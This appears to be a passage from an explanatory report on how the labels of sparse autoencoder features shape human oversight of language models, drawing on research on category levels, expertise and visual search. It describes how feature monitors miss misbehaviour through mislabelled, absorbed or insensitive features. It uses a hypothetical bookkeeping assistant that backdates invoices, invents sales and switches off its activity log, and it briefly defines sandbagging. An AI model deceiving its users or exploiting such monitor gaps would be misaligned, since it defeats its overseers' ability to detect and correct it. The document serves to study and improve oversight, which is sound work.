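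Ronge and colleagues found comparable gaps between labels and features in 2026. A feature in layer 29 of Llama 3.1, labelled "references to coffee", activates on "coffee shop" but also on "coffin", so it appears to respond to the letters "coff". Its effect on the model's writing is consistent with this. When asked to continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote about a coffin, but it used words such as "casket" when the researchers suppressed the feature.

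Other labels missed part of the range in different ways:

- A feature labelled as the word "Morocco" and related concepts also activates on "morsel" and "morals".
- A feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" activates just as readily on a photographer's exposure settings.
- A feature labelled as references to climate change is active on almost 97% of all tokens.

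A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" is the most troubling of these for an overseer. It activates mainly on words that follow phrases such as "cup of" or "drank". It activates on "cup of poison" and "We drank poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone. The label names wine and coffee, which are typical things to drink, so someone searching for a conversation about poisoning would have no reason to open this feature.

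These cases show that such mismatches exist, but not how common they are. Ronge and colleagues used short texts of their own and say that they lacked the resources for a representative sample. They also didn't trace the bad labels back to the top examples, though those examples could plausibly explain the coffee feature's label. If "coffee" and "coffin" activate the feature about equally, most of its top examples will concern coffee because people write about coffee more often. Ronge and colleagues also quote Anthropic's researchers, who acknowledged in 2023 that some features may have further meanings hidden in their low activations.

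The coffin and the email need different corrections. Someone should rewrite the label "references to coffee" because it is wrong. The label "accounting fraud" is right, but the overseer doesn't know how wide a range of cases it covers. The overseer would have found either problem by looking beyond the strongest examples.

### Showing borderline examples beside the label

One remedy is to display some weaker or less typical examples next to the label. A single sentence about a coffin would show readers that "references to coffee" is wrong, and "cup of poison" would change their idea of the drinks feature. How often such examples appear depends on how they are chosen.

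Suppose that 5% of the fraud feature's activations are on polite emails, all in the weakest fifth. The ten strongest examples will never include one of these emails. Ten examples drawn at random from all the activations have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of including at least one. The emails make up 25% of the weakest fifth, so ten examples drawn at random from there have about a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰). A display that takes a few examples from each band of activation strength is therefore much more likely to reveal the emails than a longer list of top examples.

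It is less certain that overseers would use them well. The bookends experiment gives some reason for optimism. Readers disagree most about borderline cases, so a borderline example settles a question the label leaves open. But an overseer may dismiss a weak example as noise, as in the transcript, unless the display makes clear that there are several like it. None of the studies above tested such a display on people looking for misbehaviour.

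Rosch's results suggest letting the overseer look at the examples before the label creates an expectation. Lupyan (2008) gives another reason to be cautious about naming things early. In six experiments, people who classified familiar objects as chairs, tables or lamps were later worse at recognising those objects than objects they had not classified. Lupyan argues that naming an object distorts the memory of it along the dimensions most closely tied to the name. The effect was greatest for typical objects, so an overseer may be most likely to forget the details of ordinary-looking frauds.

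The overseer may also have to write some borderline examples, because sampling can't find an email about a delayed disclosure if the source texts contain none. It helps to write near misses too. If the feature activates on a polite request to delay a disclosure but not on an equally polite request to postpone a meeting, the overseer can rule out courtesy and delay as the explanation.

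## How expertise changes the useful level

The students in Rosch and colleagues' research treated "bird" as a basic category, probably because they knew little about what separates one kind of bird from another. *The Expertise of Perception* (Tanaka and Philibert, 2022) describes another participant, an aircraft mechanic, who listed many more attributes of aeroplanes than the others did and could imagine them from different viewpoints. Overseers also differ in what they know. An auditor would know that "cut-off manipulation" means recording a transaction in the wrong accounting period, as the bookkeeping assistant does when it backdates an invoice, but many other people would not.

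### Dog experts and bird experts

In 1991 Tanaka and Taylor ran three experiments with people who had at least ten years' experience of either dogs or birdwatching. Each experiment included twelve experts of each kind, and everyone answered questions about both dogs and birds, so each person was an expert on one animal and a novice on the other. Because the experts and novices were the same people, this design rules out the possibility that the experts had better memories or tried harder.

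In the first experiment, participants had two minutes to list attributes for each name they saw, such as "animal", "bird" or "robin". An attribute counted as new only if the person had not already listed it for a broader category, so "has wings" counted for "bird" but not again for "robin". Another experiment timed how quickly they judged whether a name matched a picture, much as Rosch and colleagues' test did. The attribute figures below combine behaviours, body parts, colours and sizes. The times are for names that matched the picture.

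| Group and animal | New attributes, basic | New attributes, subordinate | Time, basic | Time, subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog experts on dogs | 7.7 | 7.8 | 630 ms | 608 ms |
| Bird experts on dogs | 8.8 | 5.6 | 638 ms | 731 ms |
| Bird experts on birds | 8.0 | 8.0 | 616 ms | 635 ms |
| Dog experts on birds | 8.2 | 5.9 | 737 ms | 824 ms |

In their own field, both groups added about as many attributes for a particular breed or species as for "dog" or "bird". In the other field, they added about a third fewer. In both fields, around 75% of the attributes added for breeds and species applied to only one of the four, so the experts' extra knowledge helped them tell similar animals apart.

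The times follow the same pattern. Experts verified "robin" or "beagle" about as fast as "bird" or "dog", while novices needed roughly 90 milliseconds longer for the narrower name. But the test was fairly easy, because participants saw a list of the 16 animals beforehand and judges had chosen wrong names whose animals looked different from those pictured. Tanaka and Taylor note that people become much more cautious when telling a retriever from a setter, so even an expert overseer may be slower to choose between two similar fraud features.

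The remaining experiment tested which names come to mind. Participants saw 86 pictures, including four dogs and four birds, and named each one as quickly as they could. They used subordinate names for 57% of the pictures in their own field and 21% of those in the other. Bird experts named the species for 74% of the bird pictures, but dog experts named the breed for only 40% of the dog pictures.

Tanaka and Taylor attribute this difference to what each group practises. Birdwatchers spend their time identifying species quickly, while dog experts mostly handle, train, groom and breed one or two breeds. Only one of the dog experts had worked directly with the breeds in the pictures. The attribute lists also reflect these activities. For each bird species, bird experts listed 5.1 new behaviours, including where the birds live and how they feed, while dog experts listed 3.2. For each dog breed,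 the dog experts' lead was much smaller, at 2.5 against 2.0.

Years of experience are therefore a poor guide to the label a person will find most natural. Someone who sorts suspicious transactions into types every day resembles the birdwatcher and may think first of "cut-off manipulation". An investigator who has spent three years on one large case may know just as much about fraud and still think first of "accounting fraud".

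### Whether the basic level moves or stays

These results could mean that an expert's basic level moves down to "robin", or that "bird" remains basic and the expert gains quick access to a second level. Tanaka and Taylor prefer the second reading. Their experts were not reliably faster at verifying correct narrow names than basic ones, and "dog" is still the broadest category whose members look alike, however much someone knows about dogs. In a 1997 study of songbird experts, Johnson and Mervis similarly concluded that expertise improved access to narrower levels, but that the original basic level kept its privileged status.

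More recent accounts use the term "downward shift". Hagen, Vuong and colleagues (2023) apply it to birdwatchers, dog judges and car enthusiasts in *A perceptual field test in object experts using gaze-contingent eye tracking*. Tanaka and Philibert also use it, but they reconcile the two views by distinguishing a "structural" basic level from a "psychological" one. The structural level depends on how things in the world resemble one another, and the psychological level depends on the observer's experience and aims. "Bird" is structurally basic for everyone, while "robin" can be psychologically basic for a birdwatcher.

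A fraud examiner can use a middle-level label such as "accounting fraud" as easily as a beginner can, provided expertise doesn't make that level harder to use. The 1991 experiments found no such loss. Dog experts verified "dog" over 100 milliseconds faster than "bird", and bird experts were about equally fast with both. Things that people know individually may be an exception. Tanaka and Philibert describe a 2009 study by Anaki and Bentin in which people took longer to verify that a tower was a tower when it was famous than when it was unknown. An overseer who has worked with one feature for months may similarly find its general label less natural than a nickname.

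### When experts' categories overlap more

Expertise may affect categories of fraud differently from categories of birds and dogs. Murphy and Wright found a different effect in 1984 when they studied more abstract categories, of the kind psychologists use to assess people. The categories of expert clinical psychologists were less distinctive than those of child counsellors, who had less expertise, and undergraduates, who had the least.

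Tanaka and Taylor offer several possible explanations for the conflict with their own results. The breeds and species they chose may be unusually distinctive, abstract categories may have a different structure from categories of objects, or experts may organise the two kinds of category differently. Neither study can distinguish between these explanations.

Kinds of deception are more like clinical categories than like kinds of birds. A beginner may associate accounting fraud with false figures and bribery with envelopes of cash. An experienced examiner sees the two as overlapping, because a company often has to record a bribe in its books under a false description. Bird experts' narrow categories became both more informative and more distinctive, but experience with fraud might make narrow labels more informative without making them easier to tell apart.

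If frauds really do overlap, the beginner's neat categories are wrong and can give false reassurance. A beginner looking for falsified accounts might skip a feature labelled "bribery" that the examiner would open.

Experts may also group cases by a different principle. *Promoting Complex Problem Solving by Introducing Schema-Governed Categories of Key Causal Models* (2023) describes a study by Chi and colleagues in which people sorted physics problems. People with more expertise tended to group the problems by underlying principle, such as the conservation of energy, while novices tended to group them by visible features, such as springs or pulleys. Similarly, a novice might group a backdated invoice and a forged letterhead together, because both are doctored documents. An auditor might group the invoice with a sale that the company recorded too early, because both shift money between accounting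 periods. The two categories overlap only partly, so making the novice's label narrower or broader will not turn it into the auditor's.

Experts sometimes disagree with each other. Tanaka and Philibert report that when Boster and Johnson asked people in 1989 how similar various fish were, sport-fishing experts' answers varied more than novices' did. The novices all relied on what they could see, such as the shape of the fins, while the experts also drew on their own experience, such as knowing that two kinds of fish are caught in the surf in summer. Two fraud examiners could similarly disagree about which of a model's features belong together.

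### What each overseer is expert in

Calling an overseer an expert is therefore not very informative without specifying the subject and the work. In a 1997 study by Medin and colleagues, which Tanaka and Philibert also describe, taxonomists, landscape workers and park maintenance staff all knew a great deal about trees but paid attention to different properties of them. An interpretability researcher, a fraud examiner and a crowd worker (someone who does short online tasks for pay) would likewise bring different knowledge to a list of features. The researcher knows how features behave and would think to ask whether one responds to fraud or only to talk about fraud. The examiner knows how frauds work. The crowd worker may know neither, but does know what ordinary lying and cheating look like.

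The label "sandbagging" could mean different things to an AI safety researcher, an examiner and a crowd worker. AI safety researchers use it for a model that deliberately does worse on a test than it could. In business, it can mean setting a forecast low so that it is easy to beat. A crowd worker may think of flood defences. The examiner is perhaps the most likely to misread the label without noticing, because the business meaning is plausible in a bookkeeping assistant and the examiner would see no reason to look the word up.

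People who lack the right category may use a familiar one instead of noticing that they don't understand. *Genomics?* (2018), which examines how a name affects people's understanding of a technology, gives the example of someone who classes a computer screen as a television because they don't know that a television contains a tuner. A label that its reader doesn't understand can therefore lead to a confident wrong answer, which is worse for oversight than an obvious gap in understanding.

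A job title doesn't show exactly what someone knows. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that expertise can be as narrow as a single subordinate category. A collie owner may say "collie" for their own dog but "dog" for every other breed. Similarly, a fraud examiner who has spent a career on supplier invoices may need a plain-language label for a feature about cryptocurrency.

Expertise also affects what people notice. According to Tanaka and Philibert, bird and car experts found pictures from their own field faster than other pictures in a crowded display. But when car experts had to find a face among pictures of cars, the cars slowed them down, and the greatest experts tended to slow the most. These experiments used pictures, so applying them to lists of labels is a guess. If they apply, a fraud examiner would quickly spot features about false invoices but might be distracted by them when the problem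 was that the assistant had switched off its activity log.

### Labels adapted to the reader

One way to deal with these differences is to word the label differently for each kind of reader while still covering the same cases. For the feature that covers only fraudulently backdated supplier invoices, an auditor could see "cut-off manipulation through supplier invoices", and a crowd worker could see "changing the date on a supplier's bill so that the cost counts in the wrong year".

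Changing how general a label is carries more risk than changing its wording. If the crowd worker's label were "accounting fraud", it would be easier to read but broader than the feature, and the worker could be falsely reassured when the feature stays inactive on an invented sale. A good adaptation therefore changes the vocabulary but keeps the label's scope the same.

Even then, every version needs checking against the feature. A dictionary of 16,384 features with separate labels for three kinds of reader has 49,152 labels. A mistake in one label misleads only the people who see it, which makes it harder for colleagues to catch. Simplifying also gives some different features the same label. An auditor may see separate labels for cut-off manipulation, fictitious suppliers and hidden debts, while a crowd worker sees "accounting fraud" for all three.

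The biggest problem may arise when one person hands a finding to another. Suppose the crowd worker reports that "the accounting fraud feature" was active in a conversation. The examiner's screen shows no feature with that name, so the examiner has to guess which of the three the worker meant. Reporting the feature's number would solve this, but people also discuss findings in meetings, write them up and search old reports for similar cases, mostly in words. If each group uses its own words, two teams could investigate the same feature without realising it.

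A team can avoid much of this by showing everyone the same label and adapting only the explanation beneath it. Some evidence suggests that the shared label should be at the middle level. *Dynamics of human categorization in a collaborative tagging system* (2015) discusses websites where users tag web pages with their own keywords. The first tag a user chooses is usually at the basic level, and users usually come to agree on such tags. Popular tags suggest which words people with different backgrounds are likely to have in common, though popularity does not make a tag accurate.

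The error rates in the 1991 experiments show the same pattern. In their own field, people wrongly rejected 3% of correct basic names and 2% of correct subordinate ones. In the other field, they rejected 4% and 10%. Experts were almost as accurate with basic names as with subordinate ones, but novices were a good deal less accurate with subordinate names. This comparison favours "accounting fraud" as a shared label only if the feature covers accounting fraud in general. If the feature is narrower, the team would have to share a narrow label and explain it to those who need help.

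The explanation should still include the expert term, because labels also affect what people learn. In a 2005 experiment that Tanaka and Philibert describe, Tanaka and colleagues trained novices on ten kinds of owl and ten kinds of wading bird. The novices saw both families equally often, but they learned species names for one and only the family name for the other. Afterwards, they had improved at telling species apart only in the family whose species names they had learned, and this improvement extended to pictures they had not seen before. Newcomers who see only the label "accounting fraud" may similarly be slow to learn how one fraud differs from another, even after reading hundreds of examples.

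## Finding a problem and confirming it call for different levels

An overseer scanning thousands of labels for anything suspicious has a different task from one checking whether a single feature's label is right. Psychologists who study visual search make a similar distinction between guidance, the stage at which something draws a person's attention to a candidate, and verification, the stage at which the person decides whether the candidate is the target. Researchers can time the two stages separately with eye tracking, and they have found that the names that help most with guidance differ from those that help most with verification.

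### Specific names for looking, basic names for deciding

In *Searching through the hierarchy*, Maxfield and Zelinsky (2012) tested whether basic names keep their advantage when people have to find the object first. They first used an ordinary verification task to select categories that showed the usual advantage. In the search experiment, each trial began with a cue, either a picture of the target or its name at one of the three levels (for a taxi, "vehicle", "car" or "taxi"). A display of objects then appeared, and the person reported whether the target was in it. Maxfield and Zelinsky measured guidance as the time from the display's appearance to the first look at the target, and verification as the time from that look to the answer.

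Pictures were the best cues at both stages. Among the names, subordinate ones guided the eyes best, and basic ones led to the fastest verification. Superordinate names were the least effective overall.

A 2009 experiment by Schmidt and Zelinsky suggests that guidance depends on how much a cue reveals about the target's appearance. According to the summary in *Attenuating the ‘attentional white bear’ effect enhances suppressive attention* (Muhl-Richardson, Tortosa-Molina and colleagues, 2022), people's first eye movement went towards the target most often after a picture. Names that included a colour, such as "brown boots" or "brown footwear", came next, followed by precise names such as "boots" and then by abstract ones such as "footwear".

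That ordering puts "brown footwear" ahead of "boots", although footwear is the broader category. Adding a concrete detail can therefore make a cue more useful, as can choosing a narrower category. The label "lies about dates" gives an overseer something definite to look for, even though it isn't a kind of accounting fraud and covers many lies that have nothing to do with money.

Yu, Maxfield and Zelinsky (2016), in *Searching for Category-Consistent Features*, built a model that accounts for both stages. They used computer vision on 4,800 photographs of common objects to extract the visual details that recur within each of 68 categories, which spanned all three levels. (They call these details features, but the details are properties of photographs, not units inside a language model.) When people searched for the same categories, the number of recurring details explained how well names at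 each level guided their eyes. This number falls as categories get broader, because taxis have more in common with each other than vehicles do.

To explain verification, the researchers multiplied the number of details by the category's distance from its siblings, which are its neighbours at the same level. These invented figures show how the two calculations can favour different names:

| Name | Recurring details | Distance from siblings | Details × distance |
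|---|---|---|---|
| vehicle | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| car | 20 | 0.6 | 12 |
| taxi | 30 | 0.2 | 6 |

"Taxi" has the most details, so it guides the eyes best. "Car" has the highest product of detail and distinctiveness, so people verify it fastest. This is close to Murphy and Brownell's idea that basic names are both informative and distinctive, except that in this model guidance depends only on informativeness. Distinctiveness starts to matter when the person is looking at one object and has to tell it apart from similar things.

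### When the alternatives look alike

Categories at the same level also differ in how uniform they are. In *Distractor similarity and category variability effects in search*, Robbins and Evdokimov (2024) took 1,200 pictures that people had arranged on a screen by visual similarity and calculated the average distance between members of a category. Among their twelve target categories, cabinets were the most uniform, with an average distance of 390, and mugs were the most varied, at 576.

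Thirty-one students then saw a category name and looked for a member of that category among 19 other pictures. In some trials the other pictures came from the 70 non-members closest to the centre of the target category, and in others from the 70 farthest from it. The next table uses the researchers' fitted slopes to estimate how a search for a mug would differ from a search for a cabinet. The researchers fitted each row separately, so the columns may not add up exactly.

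| Stage | Similar distractors | Dissimilar distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Until the first look at the target | 280 ms longer | 470 ms longer |
| From that look to the response | 600 ms shorter | no reliable difference |
| Whole search | 320 ms shorter | 420 ms longer |

People found the uniform categories sooner whatever the other pictures were. But when those pictures resembled the target category, people took longer to decide that they had found it, and the whole search took longer. The researchers' explanation is that a uniform category gives the searcher a precise mental picture, and similar objects interfere more with a precise picture than with a rough one. With greyscale pictures, people again found uniform categories sooner and took longer to confirm them, but the difference in total time was no longer reliable.

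Narrow categories usually have more uniform members, so a narrow search term probably involves the same trade-off. However, the experiment compared categories such as tables and hats and did not vary how specific the name was. An overseer looking for "backdated supplier invoices" might quickly find a promising feature. If the dictionary also has features for late invoices, reissued invoices and corrected dates, the overseer could take much longer to decide which one they have found.

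Taking longer is not a problem if the answer is right, and the students in the eye-tracking experiments were right about 97% of the time. But in an earlier experiment with 17 students, people also made more mistakes with uniform categories when the distractors were similar. So an overseer who has found a feature through a narrow term should compare that feature with its closest neighbours before accepting it.

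### How names affect the questions people ask

To confirm a label, an overseer also has to think of good questions about the feature. Ruggeri and Feufel (2015) studied this with the game Twenty Questions in *How basic-level objects facilitate question-asking in a categorization task*. In their study, 208 children and adults saw 20 names on a screen and asked yes/no questions to identify the one the computer had chosen. Some saw basic names, such as "dog" or "musician", and others saw subordinate ones, such as "Dalmatian" or "flute player".

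The researchers scored each question by its information gain, or how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. If N equally likely possibilities remain, the uncertainty is log₂(N) bits. A question that splits 20 names into two groups of ten reduces it from log₂(20) = 4.32 bits to log₂(10) = 3.32, a gain of 1 bit, the most a yes/no question can achieve. "Is it the Dalmatian?" gains only 0.29 bits on average, because the answer will probably be no, leaving 19 names. Fourteen questions that each halve the list would be enough to pick out one feature from 16,384.

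People who saw basic names asked about attributes that several items share, such as having four legs, in 58% of their questions. People who saw subordinate names did so in 43% of theirs, although the same questions would have worked, since a Dalmatian also has four legs. The average information gain was 0.8 bits with basic names and 0.7 with subordinate ones. The basic group also needed fewer questions (5.4 against 6.2), but this difference was not statistically reliable.

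Two further studies looked for the reason. In one, 136 people listed what distinguished one animal or profession from 19 others. It had either a basic name (dog or doctor) or a subordinate name (Dalmatian or dentist). With basic names, 40% of the listed attributes also applied to some of the others, so they could be used to rule out whole groups. With subordinate names, only 5% did, because people listed details like black and white spots. In the other study, people chose from six questions supplied by the researchers, and the level of the names made no difference. Subordinate names seem to affect which questions people think of, but not their ability to recognise a good one.

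An overseer who reads "backdated supplier invoices" may likewise think to ask whether the feature needs an invoice, a supplier or a date. They may not think to ask whether it needs money to be involved or someone to be deceived, although the answer to either question would eliminate a whole group of explanations. A standard list of test questions beside every feature might remove this disadvantage, as the supplied questions did in the game.

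Specific questions become more useful towards the end of a search. When only two possibilities are left, asking about one of them ("Is it the dog?") is as informative as any other question. An overseer who has narrowed a feature's meaning down to fraudulent backdating or innocent redating needs a test that separates those two, and general questions about money won't help.

Basic names may also help less with fraud than with animals. Ruggeri and Feufel found that older children and adults gained less from basic names when the items were professions, which differ in less visible ways than animals do. Types of fraud also differ in less visible ways.

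### From pictures to lists of labels

Scanning a list of labels resembles guidance, and opening one feature to check it resembles verification. Taken at face value, the eye-tracking results mean that an overseer who already suspects fraudulent backdating should search for "fraudulent backdating", but will find it easiest to check a candidate against "accounting fraud". Parts of this apply to oversight better than others.

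In the experiments, the searcher has a name in mind and looks at pictures. An overseer instead compares a search term with labels, which may be more general or more specific than the term. An overseer looking for "accounting fraud" who comes to the label "backdated supplier invoices" has to recognise that backdating invoices is a kind of accounting fraud. But if the search is for backdated invoices and the label is "dishonesty", the overseer can't tell whether the feature covers them without opening it. The experiments varied only the name in the searcher's mind, so they are evidence about search terms and not directly about labels. A broad search term doesn't require broad labels, and an overseer can more easily see that a specific label belongs to a general concern than guess what a general label leaves out.

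Overseers may also be unable to pick out a label by its meaning without reading it. A person can notice something yellow at the edge of a display before looking straight at it, but the labels in a list are all lines of similar-looking text. *Target templates specify visual, not semantic, features to guide search* notes that even with pictures, researchers have found it very hard to show that meaning, rather than appearance, guides attention. Overseers probably have to read the labels one by one or have a computer search them.

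If the software only matches words, a search for a specific term such as "invoice" returns a short list but misses a feature labelled "bills with altered dates". A search for "fraud" misses that feature too, along with every other narrow label that doesn't contain the word. A broad term can therefore work poorly unless the software matches meanings or the overseer reads the results of several searches.

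Basic names are easier to verify because they are distinctive. An overseer may spend minutes on one feature, so this distinctiveness matters more to them than how quickly they can verify a name.

Anthropic's practice of starting from a transcript in which a model behaved worryingly is roughly equivalent to using picture cues. The overseer doesn't have to think of a search term, but they must already have caught the model misbehaving.

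### Searching for a problem that nobody has described

People in Maxfield and Zelinsky's experiment knew that if a target was present, it would match the cue. Overseers often can't be sure that the problem will match their search term. A narrow term helps only if the overseer has already thought of the right problem, and one who searches for backdated supplier invoices may miss a feature for invented sales. Suppose there are 20 equally likely kinds of accounting fraud and the overseer can think of five. Searches for those five will cover the real problem only a quarter of the time, however well each search works. A search for "accounting fraud" covers all 20, as long as the overseer recognises each one from its label.

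Airport screeners typically look for weapons in general, not for a handgun or a particular model of pistol, because a narrow focus could harm the search (Frugarello, Rusconi and Job, 2024, *The label-feedback effect is influenced by target category in visual search*). An overseer doesn't know what the model has learned to do, just as a screener doesn't know what a passenger has packed.

But people are worse at broad searches. Radiologists face a version of this problem when they examine a scan for one condition and are also expected to notice anything else that matters. *How did I miss that?* models their situation by having 12 people look for three specific objects and three categories, such as animals or shoes, in the same displays. Similar experiments in *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* found that people made more errors when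 searching for categories than for specific objects, and were right in no more than 60% of category trials. If an overseer scans a list for "dishonesty" and finds nothing, that is weak evidence that nothing is there.

The misses are unlikely to be random. Muhl-Richardson and colleagues describe an experiment by Robbins and Hout in which people searched for broad categories, such as clothing, among unrelated objects. They looked more readily at typical members of the category. If the same holds for labels, a search for "dishonesty" will tend to turn up features for outright lies before features for convenient omissions.

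Frugarello and colleagues' own experiment suggests another weakness. Two hundred people searched displays of 12 objects for a garment, a "proper" weapon such as a gun or dagger, or an "improper" weapon, an everyday object that someone could use to injure, such as a hammer or scissors. Overall, people searched faster when they both read and heard the category name than when they read it while hearing white noise. In an exploratory analysis, the benefit came from garments and proper weapons. Hearing "improper weapon" did not help, perhaps because objects grouped by a use they were not made for have no common appearance for the name to bring to mind.

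This experiment varied how people received a name, not how broad the name was, so it applies only indirectly to overseers. Still, much of what an overseer fears is more like the hammer than the gun. Someone searching for "ways of keeping something from the auditors" may not recognise a label about renamed files or postponed meetings as relevant.

An overseer who can't say what to look for might try to ignore everything that belongs to normal bookkeeping. This can backfire, because people often look first at what they are trying to ignore. Muhl-Richardson and colleagues give the example of someone with a nut allergy whose attention goes to the walnut cake on a dessert menu. They also describe an experiment by Moher and Egeth in which people who knew the colour of one irrelevant item were slower and less accurate than people who had received no useful information. The evidence is mixed, since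 Arita and colleagues found that knowing which colour to ignore made people faster, though not as fast as knowing the target's colour. Filtering out routine features before the overseer sees the list would avoid this problem, but it would also remove anything the filter wrongly counted as routine.

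## The levels at which a model's own features sit

Rewording a label does not change the feature it describes, so the features in a dictionary limit which labels can be accurate. If a dictionary has one feature for backdated supplier invoices, another for invented sales and none that covers both, no single feature fits the label "accounting fraud", however easy that label would be to use.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) calls this the granularity problem. If a dictionary has fewer features than the model has concepts, it must leave some concepts out or use one feature for several of them. If it has more, some features will never activate in a meaningful way or several will share a concept. The right number of features depends on how finely someone divides the concepts. For example, accounting fraud could count as one concept or twenty.

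### How broad features split

Researchers choose the size of a dictionary before they train it. A larger dictionary usually reconstructs the model's activations more accurately, because it has room for directions that suit particular cases. Its features also tend to be narrower. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a "math" feature that splits into "algebra", "geometry" and so on.

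A simple case of feature splitting appeared in an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on Google's open model Gemma 2 2B. One feature activated on words that start with a lowercase "l" and another on words that start with a capital "L". To confirm that this was a split, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise words starting with the letter, first from one feature's activations and then from both. Adding the second feature made the classifier much more accurate, so each feature held part of the concept.

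Chanin and colleagues do not think such splits are necessarily a problem, since the parts are easy to identify and sometimes more useful than the whole. An overseer may well prefer separate features for backdated invoices and invented sales. But an overseer who wants to monitor all accounting fraud has to find every part, and the examples for one part do not show that the others exist.

### Why training silences the general feature

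Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still exists and seems to work. It results from the training objective, which favours accurate reconstruction with little feature activity.

Suppose the model represents fraud and backdating an invoice as two perpendicular directions. A token in an email about a fraudulently backdated invoice contains both, each at strength 1. An SAE with one feature per direction reconstructs this token perfectly, and the penalty on activation strengths is 1 + 1 = 2.

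The SAE can reach a lower penalty if the invoice feature's direction turns to point halfway between the fraud and backdating directions, so that it carries both. By Pythagoras' theorem, this feature can then by itself reconstruct the token at a strength of √2, or about 1.41, while the fraud feature stays at zero. The reconstruction is still perfect and the penalty has fallen from 2 to 1.41, so training moves the SAE towards this arrangement.

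This works because fraudulent backdating always involves fraud. If the invoice feature also had to cover innocent redating, its new direction would add fraud to cases that contain none and make the reconstruction worse.

Chanin and colleagues showed the effect with artificial data containing four concepts. The first was present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered all of them. They then changed the data so that the second concept occurred only with the first. The first feature stopped activating whenever the second concept was present, and the second feature's direction became a combination of both concepts. The researchers also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this situation.

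The same thing happens in real models. One feature for Gemma 2 2B activates on most words that start with "S", but not on "short", which has its own feature. Switching off the "short" feature reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than switching off any other feature did. Switching it off had no significant effect when the "starts with S" component was first removed from its direction. The narrow feature had therefore replaced the general one as the source of first-letter information for that word.

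Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, describes how a "starts with S" feature might activate on 95% of the words that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5%. Researchers can find such gaps because they know the first letter of every word, but nobody has a comparable set of correct answers for everything a model might represent as fraud.

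### A fraud feature with holes

In this invented example, a feature labelled "accounting fraud" activates on seven of ten frauds, and narrower features have taken over the other three.

| Kind of fraud | Cases | "Accounting fraud" feature | Label of the feature that activates instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged ledger entry | 4 | active | |
| Bribe recorded as a fee | 2 | active | |
| False expense claim | 1 | active | |
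| Backdated supplier invoice | 1 | inactive | changed dates on invoices |
| Invented sale | 1 | inactive | sales to new customers |
| Hidden loan | 1 | inactive | loans between related companies |

The broad feature activates only on accounting fraud, so its label looks correct, and an overseer cannot tell from its examples that three kinds of fraud are missing. The labelling model described the narrower features by their visible subject and left out the fraud.

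This can falsely reassure overseers, just as a label that is too broad can. In a conversation where the assistant invented a sale, the "accounting fraud" feature is inactive even though the model represented the sale as fraudulent, because the SAE put that information in the feature labelled "sales to new customers".

A narrower label would not solve this. "Forged ledger entries" would leave out the bribes and the expense claim, while "accounting fraud, except backdated invoices, invented sales and hidden loans" would be accurate but hard to write without testing those cases. Relabelling the narrow features would help more. The overseer could find the second one, for example, if its label were "invented sales to new customers". Monitoring all four features together would catch all ten cases, if the overseer knew they belonged together.

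The holes can also spoil a steering test. If the overseer suppresses the broad feature and the assistant still invents the sale, the narrow feature may be supplying the fraud direction, as the experiment with "short" suggests. The overseer could mistake this result for evidence that the broad feature has no influence on fraud.

When an SAE is trained to keep more features active, its features tend to miss fewer cases but activate on the wrong inputs more often. Chanin and colleagues found this tradeoff in features that detect a word's first letter, and none of the SAEs matched a simple classifier trained directly on the answers.

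### How reliably features activate on similar text

Absorption is one reason a feature may miss relevant text. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures such failures regardless of cause, defining a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on text similar to its known examples.

For each feature, the language model GPT-4.1-mini received 15 short passages that activate it, including the ten that activate it most strongly, and wrote ten new passages of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity score is the share of new passages that activate it, so seven out of ten gives a score of 0.7.

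Most of the features tested in a dictionary of about a million scored well, but some of those that looked easiest to understand did not. Of 1,347 features whose automated descriptions predicted their activations very well, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they missed at least half of the new passages, and 23 had 0.2 or less.

The new passages could have been poor imitations, so people compared some of those that failed to activate the feature with real examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed passages as indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature.

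Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from an average of 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. An overseer who chooses a larger dictionary for its finer distinctions may therefore get less reliable features.

The figures probably make the features an overseer cares about most look better than they are. Tian and colleagues left out features that activated fewer than 15 times in two million tokens, and features that often stopped activating when the surrounding text was shortened. These rules excluded 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries. Both rules could exclude a feature for a rare fraud that unfolds over several emails.

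The test also uses a feature's examples rather than its label. If the examples for the fraud feature are all forged ledgers, bribes and expense claims, the language model will probably write similar ones. The feature could then score close to 1 without being tested on an invented sale. A high score means only that the feature is reliable on cases like its existing examples.

The researchers tried adding automated descriptions to the instructions for writing new passages, but this made the passages less likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, they believe some descriptions were too general and imprecise. This preliminary test suggests that labels written by language models are sometimes broader than the features they describe.

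Changes to the model can create further gaps. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) studied pruning, which removes some of a model's weights to make it cheaper to run. They warn that an SAE can score 0.99 overall even if 5% of its features behave incorrectly, provided the others compensate. A company that prunes a model after labeling its features needs to test the important features again.

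### Dictionaries built to hold several levels

Matryoshka SAEs change the training objective so that broad and narrow features can exist side by side. In one version, the first 96 features might have to reconstruct the activations alone, then the first 288, and so on up to the full dictionary. A fraud feature among the first 96 must still fire on invoice fraud even if a later, narrower feature covers it, because the early features also have to work without the later ones. Another version varies the number of active features instead, reconstructing the same activations with the 64 strongest features, then the 128 strongest, and so on.

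Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built the hierarchy into the network. Each broad feature has its own small SAE, which runs only when the broad feature is active and contributes at most one narrow feature. The model's activation for "corgi" is then the sum of a direction for "dog" and a direction for what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. One broad feature they found concerns marriage, and its narrow features include divorce and engagement.

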